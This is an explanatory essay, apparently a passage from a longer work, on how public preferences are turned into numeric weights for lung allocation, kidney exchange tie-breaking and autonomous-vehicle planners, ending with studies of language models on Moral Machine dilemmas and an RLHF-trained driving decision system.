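score = sum of (weight × rating) over six criteria

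Each rating runs from 0 to 1. The criteria are medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, biology that makes a suitable donor hard to find (blood type, immune sensitivity and height), being under 18, having been a living donor, and placement efficiency, which means how easily and cheaply the lungs can reach the patient.

### From comparisons to weights

To find the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare the criteria two at a time, so six criteria require 15 comparisons. For each pair, they pick the more important criterion and rate how much more important it is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

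Suppose someone compares only three criteria. She thinks urgency is twice as important as survival, survival three times as important as efficiency, and urgency four times as important as efficiency. Each number in the table shows how many times as important the criterion in that row is as the criterion in that column.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
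| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in a row. Dividing each mean by the total of all three gives the weights. Saaty used matrix algebra, which gives the same result for three criteria. Her answers are slightly inconsistent, because two times three is six and she said four. The weights are a compromise between them. Saaty also devised a measure of inconsistency, so organisers can ask people to reconsider answers that are very inconsistent.

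These questions are quicker than a choice survey, but they leave out how large the differences between patients are. People can't say how much more urgency matters than distance without knowing whether the patients are 50 miles apart or 4,000. The same problem affected an estimate of the weights implicit in the old rules, which put proximity to the donor at 81% because the analysts had compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but well below 81%.

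### Who took part, and what the committee changed

Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that 196 people took part. Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 44% and patients 31%. Participants took about eight minutes on average, or roughly half a minute per comparison. Few were members of the general public, because OPTN had advertised the exercise on its website and at transplant meetings. Alcorn reminds the committee that the exercise was not an opinion poll.

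To stop the hospital professionals from dominating the result, he also calculated an average that counted six groups equally. Being under 18 came first in that average. Only the hospital professionals put urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors put being a prior living donor first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The old score had given urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, but when participants compared just these two, the general public gave urgency 36% and survival 64%.

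The committee's members had also done the exercise. According to OPTN (2020), they were due to repeat it on 23 October and met two days earlier to discuss exchange rates between the criteria. The table compares the results with the weights in the system that began in 2023. The second column doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Criterion | Old rules, estimated | Community, 2020 | Committee, final | In service, 2023 |
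|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Biology | 5% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | not included | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

Expressing one weight in terms of another shows what it means for patients. Urgency now earns up to 25 points and being under 18 earns 20, so being a child gives a patient the same advantage as four-fifths of the maximum urgency score.

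Replacing the committee's own weights with the final ones can change who gets the lungs. Suppose patient A is rated 0.8 for urgency and 0.3 for survival, patient B is rated 0.3 and 0.9, and they are alike in everything else. On these two criteria, the committee's weights give A 27.1 points and B 20.4. The final weights give A 27.5 and B 30, so B goes first.

### What the simulations could and couldn't settle

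The committee sent four alternative sets of weights for simulation rather than simply averaging its own with the community's (OPTN, 2021). Some were deliberately extreme, such as one with a weight of 40% on placement efficiency. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) reports on six further sets, using a computer model of the waiting list run on patients from 2018 and 2019. In the model, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules. The table shows the deaths under the six new sets.

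| Weight on placement efficiency | Urgency and survival equal | Urgency twice survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

OPTN chose the set of weights with 260 deaths. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021), a presentation by the committee's chair, gives the same figure for the proposal. Another set would have prevented 29 more deaths on the waiting list, but it gave less weight to how long people live after a transplant. All the groups in the 2020 exercise had wanted survival to count for more than it did under the old rules.

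The simulation could not show whether the choice was worth 29 deaths. The new score includes survival over five years, but the researchers could follow recipients for only two, and survival over those two years was similar whichever weights they used. The committee had to decide how much to trust a benefit that would mostly appear later.

### What happened after 2023

OPTN (2024) compared the new system's first year with the year before. Transplants rose 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list. Deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick for a transplant fell 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, also reports more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths in early national studies.

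The new weights may not explain all of the improvement. The simulation had predicted fewer deaths but also a lower transplant rate, so the rise in transplants probably had other causes, such as changes in the supply of donor lungs.

The simulation was also wrong about blood type. Patients with type O can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, and Valapour and colleagues predicted that their transplant rate would rise from 1.54 to at least 1.84 per patient-year. Yet within seven months OPTN revised the rating scale for blood type, rather than its weight, to improve these patients' access, according to its *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. A regulator that checked only the weights in a car's software could miss a similar fault in the estimates of probability or severity.

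People can also bypass the weights. In October 2025, the government agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in lungs given out of score order that coincided with the new system. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) warns that this may have interfered with its monitoring of fairness between blood types. If those who place organs often skip patients at the top of the list, the outcomes partly reflect their decisions. The committee had already planned another review for spring 2026, according to OPTN (2025).

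### Breaking ties between kidney exchanges

Weights can also have a much smaller role, such as breaking ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and often finds several that are equally good. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's preferences to choose between them.

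Researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should count. Another 289 people then chose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). These features make eight kinds of patient, and the researchers used a statistical model similar to the logit to give each kind a weight.

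In simulations, using the weights meant that the kinds of patient people preferred received kidneys more often, and the other kinds less often. Because the weights only broke ties, they never reduced the number of transplants in a round of matching. The exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the eight kinds of patient in the same order.

A vehicle planner could use weights this way too, by finding the paths with the lowest total risk and then preferring the one that protects cyclists. But two paths almost never have exactly the same risk, so engineers would have to decide how close counts as a tie. If they treated paths within 5% of each other as tied, the car would accept up to 5% more total risk to protect a cyclist. Somebody would have to ask the public about this tolerance because, like a weight, it would affect how the car trades one person's risk against another's.

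### Weights on principles as well as people

The 2023 journal version of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner needs another kind of weight, one for each principle for distributing risk in its cost function. One term adds up everyone's risk, another measures how unequal the risks are, a third accounts for the worst harm anyone might suffer, and a fourth makes the allowance for responsibility described earlier.

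In the earlier example, one path gives a cyclist 4 units of risk and the occupant none, while another gives each of them 2.5. The total risk is 4 on the first path and 5 on the second, and the difference is 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Suppose a simplified planner scores each path as the total plus a weight v times the difference, and picks the path with the lower score. The first path scores 4 + 4v and the second scores 5, so the planner shares the risk equally if v is above 0.25, even though this adds a unit of risk overall.

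Researchers can't infer v from a Moral Machine dilemma with one person on each side. One person dies and the other lives whatever the car does, so both outcomes are equally unequal. Researchers would have to ask people directly how much extra total risk they would accept in order to share the risk more evenly.

The simulations described earlier show that software can follow such principles, but not which weights the principles should have.

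Developers with cars on public roads disclose less about these choices than about crashes. Waymo, for example, publishes comparisons between its crash rates and those of human drivers, including for crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists, but these don't show how much weight its planner gives a cyclist. Tesla describes its driving software as a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking, so there may be no separate number for that weight that the company could disclose.

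### The motorcyclist with a helmet

A planner with published, equal weights can still treat people in ways nobody intended. In Goodall's case of two motorcyclists, the car hits the one wearing a helmet.

Suppose a rider hit by the car has a 50% chance of dying without a helmet and a 30% chance with one. If neither rider wears a helmet, the car chooses at random which one to hit. The table shows each rider's chance of dying in such an emergency.

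| | Rider A | Rider B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither wears a helmet | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| A wears one, and the planner uses this fact | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| A wears one, and the planner ignores it | 15% | 25% | 0.40 |

By putting on a helmet, A raises his own risk from 25% to 30% and brings B's down to zero. The planner minimises deaths, but it gives the benefit of A's precaution to B, who took none. If the planner ignored the helmet, A would keep the benefit and expected deaths would rise by 0.1 per emergency. The public could reasonably accept that increase, but people should see both figures before being asked.

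Testers can look for this fault by running the same simulated scene twice and changing only one fact, such as whether a rider has a helmet. They should record the rider's total risk as well as the car's path. With these figures, wearing a helmet raises the rider's total risk if it makes the car more than two-thirds more likely to hit him, because 50 divided by 30 is about 1.67. Below that point, he is still safer with the helmet, although some of its benefit goes to other people.

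The same test works for a planner that follows a strict ranking. Goodall discusses a proposal by Gerdes and Thornton in which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would cause a certain but much gentler collision. Testers who gradually lowered the chance of avoiding the collision would find that the car never switched to braking.

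Some side effects appear only in group totals. Valapour and colleagues broke down their simulated lung transplants by age, sex, race, height, blood type and region. The share going to people aged 65 or over fell from 36% to between 30% and 33%, although the score has no criterion that penalises old age. The priority for children probably explains part of the fall, and the greater attention to long-term survival may explain more of it. Waiting-list deaths in this age group also fell, so the committee could see that older people had gained as well as lost. Vehicle testers could break down their results in the same way for pedestrians, cyclists and people in small cars.

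If a group loses, the numbers alone don't show whether the loss is fair. Goodall suggests asking seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it, and whether the decision-maker gains from putting others at risk. A manufacturer whose planner protects its customers by putting cyclists at greater risk would do badly on both.

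### Revising the weights

Gros and colleagues want to keep checking their weights after the first survey. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, they describe a "Socio-Technological Feedback Loop" made up of four linked loops:

- **Governance** keeps the rules within legal and moral limits and adapts them as expectations change.
- **Design** turns the public's preferences into rules for the vehicle's behaviour.
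- **Development** builds the system and tests whether it follows those rules.
- **Operation** adapts it to local conditions and sends what people learn on the road back to the other loops.

The researchers next plan to show people simulated decisions based on the fitted weights, with the reasons for each. If people keep rejecting decisions that involve, say, breaking a traffic law, the researchers would look for a feature, or an interaction between features, that they had left out. Other countries could run their own surveys and feedback loops.

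This is a sensible plan, and it could catch the odd result in which the fitted weights rank a moderate traffic offence as preferable to a minor one. It is still only a proposal, though, and a well-written explanation of the reasons may persuade people to accept a bad decision. The researchers could hide the reasons from a random half of the participants and see how much approval depends on them.

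They could also test the car's switch from one set of weights to another. Their model has separate weights for severe and minor harms, so the car would have to classify each situation as it happened. Gros and colleagues point out that braking can turn a critical situation into a non-critical one halfway through. A small error in estimated severity could then make the car switch weights in the middle of a manoeuvre.

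Once vehicles are in service, crash records will provide feedback more slowly than transplant records do. If a city expects 100 cyclist injuries in a year, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about 10, so a 10% rise caused by new weights would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. With 400 expected injuries, the typical variation is about 20, or 5%, and a 10% rise would begin to stand out. Rather than wait for so many injuries, a regulator could measure how closely cars pass cyclists and how often they brake hard near them.

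### Asking language models about the Moral Machine

Engineers can also train a system on large amounts of data so that it learns trade-offs nobody wrote down. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained this way on text, and some researchers are exploring their use in driving. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 models and settings, each on 5,000 or 10,000 written dilemmas patterned on those in the Moral Machine.

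For each model, Takemoto calculated the nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) that the Moral Machine's researchers had calculated for people. The distance between a model and the human average is:

distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences)

Larger models were generally closer to the average, with the distance about 21% shorter for each tenfold increase in size (the number of adjustable values in the model). At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. But size explained only about half the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on other people's estimates of size for commercial models.

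In an earlier study of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) found that GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people. Updates could also reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians by 0.7, and a later one favoured pedestrians by the same amount. Newer models have replaced these, but a carmaker that updated any such model would need to repeat its tests.

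### Why a close match proves little

An exaggerated preference can be acceptable. Suppose 75% of people would spare the larger of two groups and 25% the smaller, which gives an AMCE of 0.5. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 1, far from the human average. It could match the average by sparing the smaller group a quarter of the time, but no regulator would want a car to do that.

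The distance also counts every kind of disagreement equally. A model whose preference for saving larger groups is 0.3 too strong is as far from the average as one whose preference for saving women is 0.3 too strong. The law in Europe treats these two errors very differently, since it bans weights based on sex in emergencies. Even a distance of zero would be a problem, because the model would have the same slight preferences as the Moral Machine's visitors for women, fit people and people of high status.

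These tests share the survey's other weaknesses. The models had to choose a victim, with no option to treat everyone equally. The dilemmas also state who will die, whereas a car has to estimate this from its sensors, so a model could match every human answer and still misjudge how fast a cyclist is moving.

Engineers can also change a model's answers through training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of GPT-4o trained on artificial examples from economic games. One was trained to choose what benefits itself, and the other to choose what would be best if everyone did the same. In their answers, both approved of cars that save more lives. But the self-interested version was less willing to buy such a car if family members would be at risk, while the other version's answers stayed the same.

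The first version's answers resemble those of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants, but a language model has no family to protect. Its answers show what the researchers trained it to do. A developer could train a model on a survey to make it agree with that survey, but the agreement would not be evidence that the model handles other cases well.

### Training a car on human feedback

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University propose a more direct way to learn driving ethics from people. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People compare two possible actions, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the driving software learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly.

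The software takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision. It can then stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. During training, fixed safety rules made up 30% of its reward and the learned preferences made up 70%. The researchers chose this split themselves, without asking the people whose values the system was meant to learn.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, trained the software on 160 and tested it on the other 40. They compared its choices with a rule that always minimises pedestrian casualties. With human feedback, the software followed the rule in only 17 of the 40 tests (42.5%). Without feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the people giving feedback preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to saving the most lives, and that the software faithfully learned this preference.

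The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Only two people gave feedback, as the researchers acknowledge, which is too few to show much about what the public wants. More importantly, the software never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although the rule required it in half of them. A preference for inaction or self-sacrifice doesn't explain why it would swerve right but never left. A fault in the training seems more likely, and the researchers report that the reward model had fitted noise in the feedback.

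The comparison with the rule also can't show whether the software learned what the two people wanted. To test that, the researchers would have to collect new judgements from them and compare those with the software's choices. The better result without feedback is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers rewarded that version directly through the simulated environment instead of having it infer what people preferred.

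The study shows that engineers can connect people's comparisons to a system that chooses manoeuvres, and that the result can go badly wrong without any obvious warning. With an explicit cost function, an investigator could look up the weight on a pedestrian, trace how it led to a decision and correct it. With a learned system, testers would have to infer the weight from behaviour, for example by running thousands of scenes in which a cyclist's risk rises in small steps and noting when the car changes its path. They would have to repeat this after every update.
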